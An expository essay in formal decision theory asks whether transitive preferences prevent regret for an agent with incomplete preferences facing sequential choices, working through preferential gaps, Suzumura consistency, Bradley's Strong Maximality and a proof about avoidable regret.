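# Does transitivity prevent regret in sequential choice with incomplete preferences?

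## Incomplete preferences and the question of regret

In the theory of rational choice, a preference is a comparative evaluation of options by an agent, usually a person but sometimes a group. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Its preferences are incomplete if neither holds for at least one pair. Completeness is a common assumption in economics and Bayesian decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, but in everyday life people often lack complete preferences and do not need them. For example, someone choosing one of five objects who prefers the first to all the others does not need to rank the other four.

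An agent with incomplete preferences may pick either of two options it has not ranked, since it prefers neither. Over a series of choices, such picks can leave it with something worse, by its own preferences, than an option it passed up earlier. One candidate remedy is to require transitive preferences, meaning that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z. A weaker requirement is that its strict preferences never form a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

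### Indifference and gaps

Accounts of preference usually start with a single relation, weak preference, where "X ≽ Y" means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. For any two options X and Y, there are four possible cases, depending on whether X ≽ Y holds and whether Y ≽ X holds.

| Is X ≽ Y? | Is Y ≽ X? | Relation between X and Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | strict preference for X, written X ≻ Y |
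| no | yes | strict preference for Y, written Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference, written X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap |

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls the relation in the last row a "preferential gap". Completeness requires that no pair of options fall in that row.

Indifference and a gap look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. An example of the philosopher Joseph Raz, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, retell, helps to separate them. A woman can have a successful career as a lawyer or a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither strikes her as better. Now raise the lawyer's salary slightly. She certainly prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, but she may still not prefer it to the career in music. (Raz put this in terms of which career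 is better, rather than which one she prefers, but the structure is the same.)

Call the better-paid legal career A, the original legal career A−, and the musical career B. She prefers A to A−, so if she were indifferent between A− and B, she should also prefer A to B. This follows from transitivity, which implies that if she is indifferent between two options, anything she strictly prefers to one she also strictly prefers to the other. But she does not prefer A to B, so she was not indifferent between A− and B. Since she did not prefer either of them to the other, her preferences have a gap between A− and B.

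The improvement has to be small for the test to work, because a large enough salary might settle the matter in favour of law even if there is a gap at the lower figure. A gap differs from a tie in that it survives at least some changes that would break a tie. Gustafsson calls a version of an option a "souring" if it is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and he calls the opposite a "sweetening". A− is a souring of A. He builds the test into the meaning of a gap because the distinction between gaps and indifference would otherwise make no practical difference. If we relabelled all the indifferences of an agent with perfectly orthodox preferences as gaps and changed nothing else, the agent would be no easier to exploit than before, and for practical purposes it would be the same agent. He therefore treats a supposed gap as indifference if every souring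 would break it.

Having no preference between two options can't always be represented as equal value on a scale. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) show this in *Why Not Subagents?* with an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom as a pizza topping and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. The careers example has the same structure, with music in the place of anchovy.

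Sometimes a person has no ranking of two options only because she hasn't thought about them or lacks a fact about them, and she would rank them if she looked into it. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. A pair that the agent has never considered may therefore already fall under one of the first three rows of the table. The gaps that matter here are those that remain after comparison, as one might for somebody asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Whether a rational agent may have such gaps is a separate dispute, in which the small-improvement test serves as a premise.

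### Choosing when nothing is best

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is strictly preferred to it. The economist Amartya Sen complains in *Reason and Justice* that writers on ethics often overlook the difference. The two are equivalent when an agent's preferences are complete, because any option to which nothing is strictly preferred is then at least as good as every other.

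When preferences have a gap, an option can be maximal without being optimal. If the woman is offered only A− and B, neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is optimal, and a rule that permitted only optimal choices would permit her nothing. Both are maximal, because she prefers neither to the other. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) sets out the general result for finite collections of options. Every menu contains an optimal option exactly when the preferences are complete and acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its starting point. Acyclicity alone is enough for every menu to contain a maximal option. Suppose someone starts at any option on the menu and keeps moving to one she prefers. Without cycles she never returns to an option she has left, so on a finite menu she must eventually stop, and the option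 she stops at is maximal because she prefers nothing else on the menu to it.

This is the main reason for letting agents with preference gaps choose by maximality, which permits any maximal option. Sen (1997) adds in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Not everyone accepts this rule. On Ruth Chang's view, as Andersson and Hsieh describe it, some positive relation between the options has to justify a choice, so no objectively rational choice is possible between truly incomparable options. Bradley allows that there might be situations in which no choice is permissible, but he denies that incomparability produces them. His position seems more useful for an agent that must act, since a rule that forbids both careers does not help the woman choose between them.

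Under maximality, adding an option to a menu can rule out one of two permissible options while leaving the other permissible. From a menu of A− and B, the woman may pick either. If A is added, A− is no longer permissible, because she prefers A to it, but B still is. Bradley describes this pattern and thinks it correct. It cannot arise with complete and transitive preferences, because two options that are both permissible on the smaller menu must then be tied, so any new option preferred to one is preferred to both. The pattern matters a good deal in sequential choice, because whether A− is permissible for an agent with incomplete preferences depends on whether A is still available.

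### Permissible, mandatory and actual choices

Bradley distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences make permissible, those they make mandatory, and those the agent in fact makes. If she prefers A to A− and these are the only options, A is mandatory. If the options are A− and B, both are permissible and neither is mandatory, but she will still choose one. Her choice is then arbitrary, meaning that no preference favours it over the other permissible options. Arbitrary choices also occur under indifference. An arbitrary choice may still have a cause, and Bradley mentions how the problem is framed, the salience of one option, and social norms.

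Choices are therefore weak evidence about preferences. If someone takes a banana when an apple was available, we learn only that her preferences allowed the banana. They may have allowed the apple too. For the same reason, Bradley argues, the fact that an agent always manages to choose does not show that its preferences are complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023), a paper about whether AI systems with preferential gaps would act against their own interests, gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water placed in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but going to the water was just as permissible when it set off.

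### Decision trees and regret

A decision tree is a diagram of choices made in sequence. Each square represents a choice, and each line leaving it represents an option. Suppose the first square has two lines. One leads directly to an outcome, such as a job at a law firm. The other leads to a second square, where the options are a place in an orchestra and a different job in law. A plan specifies what to choose at each square the agent will reach by following the plan, so this tree has three plans, one for each outcome. Unless stated otherwise, the agent knows the whole tree before it starts, and its preferences stay the same throughout.

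Let F be the option the agent ends with. The agent has regret if, at some square on its way, it could still have reached an option that it strictly prefers to F. Any option within reach at a later square was already within reach at the first one, so in a tree that does not change, the agent has regret exactly when F is not maximal among all the outcomes in the tree. A gap between F and an option the agent passed up is not enough. For example, if the woman ends with music after turning down the better-paid legal career, she has no regret in this sense.

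Regret in this sense also has little to do with the feeling of regret. Andersson and Hsieh point out that a person who chooses two scoops of vanilla over one scoop of chocolate may feel that she has lost something irreplaceable, even though she clearly prefers the vanilla. She may feel regret despite having the option she prefers. Conversely, an agent could end up with a dominated option and feel no regret.

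Andersson and Hsieh describe a person who gives up music for a legal career slightly worse than the one she first turned down, then gives that up for a slightly worse career in music, and so on. Each switch is permissible, but the total loss grows. As they report, John Broome replies that ending up worse off than one could have been is not inherently irrational. People change their minds, and someone who disowns her earlier choice has nothing to explain. He is puzzled only by a person who endorses both decisions at the same time. This seems right for someone who has changed her mind, but it does little to defend an agent that sees the whole decision tree in advance and keeps the same preferences. If such an agent is willing at the outset to go through with both steps, it endorses both decisions at once, which is what puzzles Broome.

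An agent with complete preferences can still regret a choice if it doesn't know the whole decision tree. Petersen considers an agent that is indifferent between two branches, takes one, and discovers too late that the other led to something better. The more interesting regret is the kind that can arise from choosing arbitrarily when preferences have gaps.

### The chain case and the souring case

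Two sets of preferences produce it, and the tree just described will do for both.

In the chain case, the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a preferential gap between X and Z. It can take Y or go on to a second choice, between X and Z. It goes on because it prefers X to Y. At the second choice, it prefers neither X nor Z to the other, and it picks Z, even though it could have had Y, which it prefers to Z.

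In the souring case, A is a legal career, A− is the same career at a lower salary, and B is a career in music. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. At the first choice it can take A or go on, and at the second it can take A− or B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it goes on in order to keep the music career available. At the second choice it prefers neither option to the other and picks A−, so it ends up with a lower salary than if it had taken A. Gustafsson discusses this tree as a series of trades in which the agent gives up A for B and then B for A−. This is a money pump, a series of choices that leads the agent to a sure loss. But it is non-forcing, because the agent's preferences seem to permit each trade without requiring both, so an exploiter could not count on the agent making the second trade.

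In both cases the agent followed maximality at the last square, where the option it would later regret losing was no longer available. Could arbitrary choice still lead to regret if the agent's preferences had to be transitive?

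## Acyclic, Suzumura-consistent and transitive preferences

Only the chain case violates transitivity. The agent finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, so transitivity requires X ≽ Z, but the agent has a gap between X and Z. In the souring case, the agent ranks only A and A− against each other, so no chain of preferences runs through a third option. Some economists and philosophers think that transitivity is too much to require of an agent that may have gaps, and they have proposed weaker conditions that allow the chain case.

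### Four conditions

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Weak preference carries over from one link to the next |
| Quasi-transitivity | If X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z | Strict preference carries over, though indifference need not |
| Suzumura consistency | If X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁ | No cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one |
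| Acyclicity | If X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁ | No cycle consists of strict preferences alone |

The third condition takes its name from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, who introduced it in 1976.

Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, quasi-transitivity and acyclicity. If preferences are transitive, applying transitivity repeatedly to a chain of weak preferences shows that the first option is weakly preferred to the last. The last therefore can't be strictly preferred to the first, so the preferences are Suzumura-consistent. They are also quasi-transitive. If X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, transitivity gives X ≽ Z. Z ≽ X can't also hold, because together with X ≽ Y it would give Z ≽ Y, which contradicts Y ≻ Z. So X ≻ Z. Suzumura consistency and quasi-transitivity each imply acyclicity, but neither implies the other.

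Three options are enough to distinguish the conditions. The first four rows below follow examples in *Quasi-transitive and Suzumura consistent relations* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2011) and *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023).

| Preferences | Acyclic | Suzumura-consistent | Quasi-transitive | Transitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, X ∼ Z | yes | no | no | no |
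| X ∼ Y, Y ∼ Z, Z ≻ X | yes | no | yes | no |
| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, gap between X and Z (the chain case) | yes | yes | no | no |
| X ≻ Y, Y ∼ Z, gap between X and Z | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A ≻ A−, gap between B and each of them (the souring case) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second row has a well-known motivation. In Luce's 1956 thought experiment, retold by Bossert and colleagues, a coffee drinker cannot distinguish between cups that differ by 0.1 grams of sugar. If she is indifferent between any two such cups and her indifference is transitive, she must also be indifferent between an unsweetened cup and one with 10 grams of sugar, which most people are not. Quasi-transitivity lets her prefer the unsweetened cup while remaining indifferent at each small step.

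However, it leaves her open to a money pump. Suppose she starts with the unsweetened cup and accepts each slightly sweeter cup in exchange, since she finds it just as good as the one she has. When she reaches the sweetest cup, she would pay to have the first one back. Bossert (2008), in *Suzumura Consistency*, observes that Suzumura consistency is exactly the condition that excludes such a series of trades. This assumes that an agent trades only for something it finds at least as good as what it has. In the souring case, an agent that trades A for B and then B for A− trades across gaps. It does not find B at least as good as A, or A− at least as good as B, so Suzumura consistency does not exclude these trades.

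### Maximal options and coherent extensions

Acyclicity is both sufficient and necessary for every finite menu to contain a maximal option. If an agent's strict preferences form a cycle, a menu of just the options in that cycle has no maximal option, because the agent prefers another option on the menu to each of them. Acyclicity is therefore enough if the agent only needs a permissible option on every finite menu.

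Quasi-transitivity adds what economists call path independence. Suppose an agent splits a menu into parts, keeps the maximal options from each part, and then chooses among those. With path independence, the options it could end up with are the same as if it had chosen from the whole menu at once. The chain case lacks this property. Only X is maximal among X, Y and Z. But if the agent first compares X with Y and discards Y, then X and Z are both maximal, because Y, the option it prefers to Z, is gone.

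Suzumura consistency concerns how the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences. A coherent extension is a complete and transitive ranking that preserves all the agent's strict preferences and indifferences. Nishimura and Ok (2018) explain in *Preference Structures* that if strict preferences didn't have to stay strict, a ranking that made the agent indifferent between all options would count as an extension of any preferences.

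Suzumura proved that preferences have a coherent extension if and only if they are Suzumura-consistent. To see why consistency is necessary, suppose that X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ but Xₙ ≻ X₁. Any transitive ranking that keeps the chain must include X₁ ≽ Xₙ, so it can't also keep the strict preference for Xₙ over X₁.

For the other half, we start with Suzumura-consistent preferences over finitely many options. We form their transitive closure by adding X ≽ Z wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Z. This keeps every strict preference, because Suzumura consistency rules out a chain from Z to X when X ≻ Z. If two options V and W are still unranked, we rank V above W. This could create a forbidden cycle only if a chain already led from W to V, but then the closure would have included W ≽ V and the pair would already have been ranked. We then take the closure again and repeat with another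 unranked pair. Each round leaves fewer unranked pairs, so we eventually reach a complete ranking.

Earlier theorems derived the same conclusion from transitivity. Bossert points out that Suzumura's result identifies the weakest sufficient condition, and that quasi-transitivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a coherent extension. The coffee drinker's preferences are quasi-transitive but have no coherent extension, while the preferences of the agent in the chain case have one but are not quasi-transitive.

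### What completeness changes

The conditions differ less when preferences are complete. Suppose the agent in the chain case has to compare X with Z. If it prefers X, its preferences are transitive. If it is indifferent, its preferences are those in the first row of the table. If it prefers Z, it has a cycle of strict preferences. Suzumura consistency rules out the last two cases, so the agent must prefer X. The same reasoning works for chains that include indifferences. For complete preferences, then, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity, and so it now implies quasi-transitivity. But quasi-transitivity and acyclicity are still weaker than transitivity, as the complete preferences in the first two rows show.

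This means that the choice between transitivity and Suzumura consistency arises only if we don't assume completeness. Bossert and Suzumura show that preferences are transitive exactly when, for every X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, the agent doesn't prefer Z to X and has no gap between X and Z. Suzumura consistency already rules out preferring Z to X. So for someone who accepts Suzumura consistency, the only further question about transitivity is whether the agent must be able to compare X and Z in such cases.

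### Bradley's teacher

Bradley thinks rational preferences need not be transitive. He denies that rationality requires completeness, and argues that transitivity brings some of it back by requiring comparisons that an agent may have no adequate basis for making. In his example, a teacher knows her students' scores only to within an interval.

| Student | Maths | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
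| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two intervals overlap, she regards the students as on a par in that subject. If one student's lowest possible score is higher than the other's highest, she regards the first as better.

Ann is better than Bob at maths, since 80 is more than 65, and their English intervals overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths, but Bob is narrowly better at English, 66 against 65, so the teacher ranks them level. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, since she ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol. Bradley denies that rationality compels her to draw this conclusion, given that the scores don't discriminate between Ann and Carol, though he does not deny that she may draw it. In his view, rationality requires only that she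 not rank Carol above Ann, and he extends this requirement to chains of any length by adopting Suzumura consistency.

### Strong Maximality

Allowing such preferences creates a problem for maximality as a choice rule. Suppose the teacher has one prize to give to one of the three. She can't give it to Bob, because she ranks Ann above him. Under maximality she may give it to Carol, since she ranks nobody above Carol. Yet she ranks Carol level with Bob, so it seems odd that she may give it to one and not the other. Bradley requires that if an agent is indifferent between two options, on any menu containing both, either both are permissible or neither is.

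To ensure this, he proposes a rule he calls Strong Maximality. The agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another on the menu. Then it eliminates any remaining option if it is indifferent between that option and an eliminated one, and it repeats this second step until it can eliminate no more. It may choose any option that remains. In the example, the teacher eliminates Bob because the teacher strictly prefers Ann to him, and then Carol because the teacher is indifferent between her and Bob. The teacher is not indifferent between Ann and Carol, so the process stops and the prize must go to Ann.

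If only Ann and Carol are candidates, neither step eliminates anybody, and the teacher may choose either. She may also choose Carol when the candidates are Bob and Carol. So Carol is permissible on each of these two menus but not on the menu that combines them. Under maximality this could never happen, because if nothing on either menu is preferable to Carol, nothing on the combined menu is. Bradley proves that Strong Maximality avoids the pattern exactly when strict preference carries over across indifference, so that X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z imply X ≻ Z. (The proof assumes that the rule always leaves something to choose.)

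He also proves that, for finite sets of options, Strong Maximality leaves at least one permissible option on every menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent. The preferences in the first row of the table of preferences, X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and X ∼ Z, are not. The agent eliminates Y and Z in the first step, then eliminates X in the second because it is indifferent between X and Z, so no option remains. Maximality would have left X. Suzumura consistency prevents this because elimination at the second step spreads only through indifference, so we can treat all the options linked by indifferences as a single group. A cycle of strict preferences among such groups would be a cycle of weak preferences containing a strict one, which Suzumura consistency rules out, so at least one group survives.

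If the agent's preferences are transitive, Strong Maximality permits exactly the options that maximality does. Any option the agent eliminates at the second step is indifferent to one it has already eliminated. Transitivity then implies that the agent strictly prefers something on the menu to both, so the first step would have eliminated both. The two rules therefore differ only for agents whose preferences, like the teacher's, are not transitive.

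Bradley considers the objection that his rule brings transitive indifference back in disguise. He replies that the agent can carry out the elimination without ever forming a preference for Ann over Carol. This is true, but whenever Bob is on the menu she chooses as if she had that preference. When Bob is absent, she doesn't. If she narrows the field in stages, first choosing Ann over Bob and then comparing Ann with Carol, she may end up with Carol, whom the rule forbids when all three are candidates. Strong Maximality loses path independence here, although the teacher's preferences are quasi-transitive and plain maximality would keep it. (Dynamic Strong Maximality, a later adaptation of the rule to decision trees, also takes account of options that were available earlier.)

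### Does a chain settle how its ends rank?

A defender of transitivity can answer Bradley by appealing to coherent extensions. In the chain case, the only coherent extension ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and X above Z. More generally, as Bossert and colleagues note, every transitive extension of an agent's preferences contains their transitive closure. So if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Z, every coherent extension includes X ≽ Z, and if at least one link is strict, it includes X ≻ Z.

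In the souring case, by contrast, B can go above A, level with A, between A and A−, level with A−, or below A−. The only ranking common to all five extensions is A above A−. An agent with these preferences could therefore rank B in any of these ways without giving up a preference it already has. The chain case allows only one ranking of X and Z, so on this view an agent that leaves them unranked is ignoring something that its own preferences imply.

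Bradley could say that an agent's preferences can be consistent before she has drawn every conclusion from them, just as a person's beliefs can. That excuses an agent who has not yet compared X with Z, but it is less convincing if the gap remains after she has compared them and noticed the chain. Bradley also recommends Suzumura consistency partly because it guarantees a coherent extension. If it matters that an agent could fill her gaps coherently, it should also matter that a particular gap can be filled in only one way. Still, the reply is not a proof, because it assumes that an agent is committed to whatever the transitive extensions of her preferences have in common, and someone who doubts transitivity may doubt this too.

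Groups give a reason for doubt. Bossert and Suzumura consider a rule by which a group of four ranks one option above another if somebody favours it and nobody objects, or if three members favour it and one opposes it. Suppose two members rank the options X, Y, Z from best to worst, the third ranks them Z, X, Y, and the fourth ranks them Y, Z, X. The group then ranks X above Y and Y above Z, each by three to one. It splits two against two on X and Z, so it has a gap there and its preferences are those of the chain case. This gap is not an oversight, since the group has counted the votes on X and Z and could rank X above Z only by siding with two members against the other two.

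Requiring quasi-transitivity would severely restrict how such groups can form preferences. Bossert and Suzumura consider rules that respect unanimity, treat all members alike and all options alike, and work for any combination of members' rankings. If the group's preferences must always be both Suzumura-consistent and quasi-transitive, only one such rule is left: the group finds one option at least as good as another only when every member does. The group would avoid the chain by giving up its preferences for X over Y and for Y over Z, since at least one member disagrees with each. The argument from extensions is more persuasive for a single person who makes all three comparisons herself.

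Formally, the argument applies to the teacher. The only coherent extension of her ranking puts Ann first, with Bob and Carol tied below her. But an extension has to keep the tie between Bob and Carol, so the strength of the argument depends on whether the teacher is really indifferent between them.

By the small-improvement test, the teacher isn't indifferent between Bob and Carol. Suppose Bob's English score rises to 76–85 and his maths score stays the same. The teacher's method ranks the improved Bob above the original, because his English is now clearly better. But he still ranks level with Carol, since each of them is still better at one subject. The improvement doesn't break the supposed tie, so it is a gap. Bradley suggests much the same test later in his paper. He says that if an agent is indifferent between two options, no third option should be strictly preferable to one of them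 and not to the other. Yet the teacher strictly prefers Ann to Bob but not to Carol. If we count Bob and Carol as a gap, the teacher's only remaining preference is for Ann over Bob. Her preferences then have the same structure as in the souring case and are transitive, so they are not a counterexample to transitivity.

Her way of ranking students level also violates Suzumura consistency, the condition Bradley wants to keep. Suppose there are three more students: Dan with 80–90 in maths and 50–60 in English, Eve with 65–75 and 58–68, and Fay with 50–60 and 66–76. The teacher ranks Dan above Eve and Eve above Fay, because in each pair the first student is better at maths and their English scores overlap. But she ranks Dan and Fay level, because Dan is better at maths and Fay is better at English.

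If she counts Dan and Fay as a gap instead, she has the preferences of the chain case, and they don't look foolish. At each step she disregards a possible shortfall in English, and over two steps the shortfalls add up to one she can't disregard. A defender of transitivity would say that the two strict preferences are the mistake. Eve's English score could be as much as 18 marks higher than Dan's, so the teacher claims more than she knows when she treats overlapping intervals as equal. This objection seems right if the preferences are supposed to track the students' actual marks, but less clearly right if she doesn't care about differences her test can't establish.

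We could also set the scores aside and stipulate that the teacher is indifferent between Bob and Carol. If she regards them as exactly equal in merit, then since she prefers Ann to Bob, she should also prefer Ann to Carol, and the argument from extensions works as well as it does for the chain case. If, like the coffee drinker, she is indifferent only because the differences are too small for her to notice, we have little reason to expect her indifference to carry over from one comparison to the next. This is a problem for transitivity whether or not her preferences have gaps.

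One can accept the argument for chains of strict preferences without deciding about indifference, by requiring both Suzumura consistency and quasi-transitivity. Bossert and colleagues show that any Suzumura-consistent preferences can be extended to meet both conditions. The agent adds only a strict preference between the ends of each chain of strict preferences. In the chain case, the agent adds X ≻ Z, which removes the gap that allowed it to pick Z after passing up Y. The teacher, whose preferences already meet both conditions, can leave Ann and Carol unranked.

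## The regret that transitivity prevents

The chain case is worse for the agent when its options appear in a different order. If it chooses first between Y and going on, as in the tree described earlier, it risks regret but can still avoid it by taking X at the second choice. Suppose instead that it first sees only X and Z. It has a gap between them, so maximality permits either, and it picks Z. X is then no longer available, but Y, which the agent had not considered, becomes available, and the agent can keep Z or swap it for Y. It will have regret either way, because keeping Z means forgoing Y, which it prefers to Z, and taking Y means ending up with something worse than X, which it passed up at the start.

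This could happen to the group of four in Bossert and Suzumura's example, which ranks X above Y and Y above Z by three votes to one and splits evenly on X and Z. Suppose the group is filling a job, and X and Z are the first two applicants. The members toss a coin and choose Z, and X accepts a post elsewhere. Y then applies before Z has signed a contract. Whichever of the two the group hires, it could have had an applicant whom three of the four members prefer, namely X if it hires Y and Y if it hires Z.

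An agent with transitive preferences would prefer X to Z, so it would take X and keep it when Y appeared. Acyclicity and Suzumura consistency do not prevent this regret, because the preferences in the chain case satisfy both.

### Mistake or bad luck?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen uses an example with this structure to argue that an agent with gaps needs transitive preferences if it may come across options it did not foresee (awareness growth). But the agent may only have been unlucky, since it would have taken X if it had known about Y.

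Petersen gives a case of this sort of bad luck. Suppose, as in the souring case, that an agent prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. It must choose between two branches, and it believes that the first leads to A− and the second to B. In fact, the second leads to a choice between B and A. If the agent takes A− and then learns the truth, it regrets its choice because it could have reached A. But an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between A− and B, and preferred A to both, could have made the same choice and had the same regret. Petersen therefore attributes the regret to the agent's unawareness, not to the gaps in its preferences.

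The chain case is different because the only coherent extension of the agent's preferences ranks X above Z, so no agent with complete preferences that shares these preferences could have made the first pick. In the bad-luck case, some coherent extensions rank A− equal to or above B, and an agent with one of those could also have taken A−. Petersen argues that an agent with transitive preferences never chooses arbitrarily between two options if all its coherent extensions rank the same one strictly higher.

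This holds for any menu. Suppose an agent with transitive preferences picks a maximal option M. It could rank M above every option on the menu that it has not ranked against M, and keep all its other preferences. This would create a forbidden cycle only if a chain of weak preferences led from one of those options back to M, but transitivity would then already have ranked that option against M. So an agent with complete preferences that include all of the first agent's could have made the same pick. In the chain case, by contrast, ranking Z above X immediately creates a cycle.

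Petersen's formal definition fits this argument less well. Under it, an agent fails under awareness growth if it does not end with a strongly maximal option of the whole enlarged tree, even though such an option is available after the discovery. Because of the availability requirement, the agent that took A− does not fail. Read literally, the definition also clears the agent in the chain case, because X is gone by the time Y appears, yet Petersen counts that case as a failure in a footnote. The comparison with coherent extensions seems the better test, since it separates the two cases without relying on what is still available.

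Petersen calls the first pick a foreseeable mistake, which seems too strong if the agent had never thought of Y. It could not have foreseen that Y would turn up, or perhaps even that something like Y was possible. But it could have worked out that X was the safer choice just from knowing how it would rank X, Y and Z if it compared them. By contrast, the agent that took A− could have known everything about its own preferences and still not have known what choosing B would lead to.

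### When regret is always avoidable

The chain case shows that some intransitive preferences can make regret inevitable after a choice that looked harmless. Transitive preferences always leave a way to avoid regret, however many surprises follow, and the exact condition for this is slightly weaker than transitivity. The result below is a new derivation, not Petersen's, but it supports his view of the chain case.

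Suppose an agent starts with a finite menu and picks a maximal option from it. Then finite batches of unforeseen options arrive, one after another. Each time, the agent can keep the option it has or swap it for one of the new ones, and anything it passes up is gone for good. The result is:

The agent's strict preferences are transitive if and only if it can avoid regret throughout, whatever the first menu, whichever maximal option it picks from that menu, and whatever series of batches follows.

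Suppose first that strict preference is transitive. The agent holds an option H and prefers none of the options available so far to H. A new batch of options arrives. If the agent prefers none of the new options to H, it keeps H and has no regret.

If the agent prefers some options in the new batch to H, the option it holds, it can pick one, N, that is maximal among those, since transitive strict preferences contain no cycles. By transitivity, it would also prefer to H anything it preferred to N, so it prefers nothing else in the batch to N. If it preferred to N some option P that it passed up earlier, then by transitivity it would also prefer P to H. But it prefers none of the earlier options to H, so it prefers none of them to N. It can therefore swap H for N without regret, and the same argument applies to the next batch with N in place of H.

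If strict preference is not transitive, then for some three options X, Y and Z, the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but does not prefer X to Z. Let the first menu contain X and Z. Z is maximal, so the agent may pick it. If Y then becomes available, the agent has regret whether it keeps Z or takes Y. This is true whether the agent has a gap between X and Z, is indifferent between them, or prefers Z.

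The first half of the proof gives the agent a rule, which is to move only to an option that it strictly prefers to its current one and that is maximal among those now available. Suppose the woman choosing between law and music prefers a higher salary within each career and, for the salaries on offer, has a gap between any legal job and any musical one. She turns down a legal job at $60,000 for a musical one at $40,000. Then four more jobs become available, in law at $55,000 and $70,000 and in music at $45,000 and $50,000. Under the rule, she takes the musical job at $50,000. She has no regret, because she doesn't prefer any of the other jobs to it, including the legal job she turned down at the start.

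She can follow the rule without remembering the first legal job. She only has to compare the new jobs with one another and with her current one, and transitivity ensures that she won't switch to a job worse than the one she turned down. The rule is stricter than necessary, since she could have taken the legal job at $70,000 without regret. But maximality doesn't require her to follow the rule. If the new batch had contained only the legal job at $55,000, maximality would have let her swap music for that job, which is worse than the legal job she first turned down. Transitive preferences make this kind of regret avoidable, but an agent that switches freely between options it can't rank may not avoid it.

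The result requires that the agent can keep the option it already has. If each new batch replaced that option, even an agent with complete preferences could have unavoidable regret. The new options must also be available when the agent discovers them. In Petersen's bad-luck case, the agent discovers A only after taking the wrong branch, when no preferences could help it.

The result also doesn't determine how an agent with intransitive preferences should change them. In the chain case, the agent could add a preference for X over Z, or give up its preference for X over Y or for Y over Z. The group of four would give up both if it ranked by unanimity. It could then hire Z without regret, because it would no longer prefer Y to Z as a group, though three members still would. An agent with no strict preferences never has regret. So avoiding regret is a reason to add the missing preference only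 if the agent has good reason to keep the other two.

### Chains that include indifference

The result requires only quasi-transitivity, but Petersen imposes full transitivity. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. These preferences are quasi-transitive but not transitive. The agent again picks Z over X, and then Y becomes available.

Under maximality the agent may keep Z, and if it does, it has no regret, because it prefers neither X nor Y to Z. It may also swap Z for Y, since it finds them equally good. Then it does have regret, because it prefers X to Y, though not to Z. Under the rule from the proof, the agent keeps Z, since it doesn't strictly prefer Y to Z.

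Strong Maximality is stricter, because it also eliminates any option the agent finds level with an eliminated one. The agent can still pick Z when only X and Z are on the menu, but with all three on one menu the rule would leave only X, just as it left only Ann in the teacher's case. Once Y has turned up, X is gone, so the agent can't reach anything that Strong Maximality would have permitted on the full menu. If it keeps Z, it fails the rule's standard for the full menu but has no regret, because it doesn't prefer any option it could have had to Z.

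Petersen builds his own rule for sequential choice on Strong Maximality, which may explain why he asks for more than quasi-transitivity. His comparison with coherent extensions also counts against the agent here. Any coherent extension has to rank X above Y and Y level with Z, and therefore X above Z, so again no complete agent with these preferences could have made the first pick. This objection is weaker if the agent merely can't tell Y and Z apart, as with the coffee drinker's cups, and the lack of regret then seems a good defence.

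Even Strong Maximality requires less than full transitivity. If the agent's preferences are Suzumura-consistent, the rule always leaves something to choose. The agent can then always reach an option that the rule would permit on the full menu if and only if X ≻ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≻ Z. If this condition holds, the second step of the elimination removes nothing further, so Strong Maximality coincides with maximality and the earlier proof applies. If it fails for some X, Y and Z, Suzumura consistency implies that there must be a gap between X and Z, and the agent has the preferences of either the chain case or the variant just described.

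Some intransitive preferences meet this condition. An agent might be indifferent between X and Y, prefer Y to Z, and have a gap between X and Z. If it chooses Z when offered X or Z, and Y later becomes available, it will switch to Y. It has then lost nothing by passing up X, because it finds Y just as good.

### The chain case with foresight

Suppose the agent knows from the start that Y will be available if it picks Z. It can then use backward induction, working out what it would choose at the last square and reasoning back to the first. At the last square it would choose Y over Z, so its first choice is in effect between X and Y, and it takes X. The gap between X and Z makes no difference, because the agent knows it would not keep Z.

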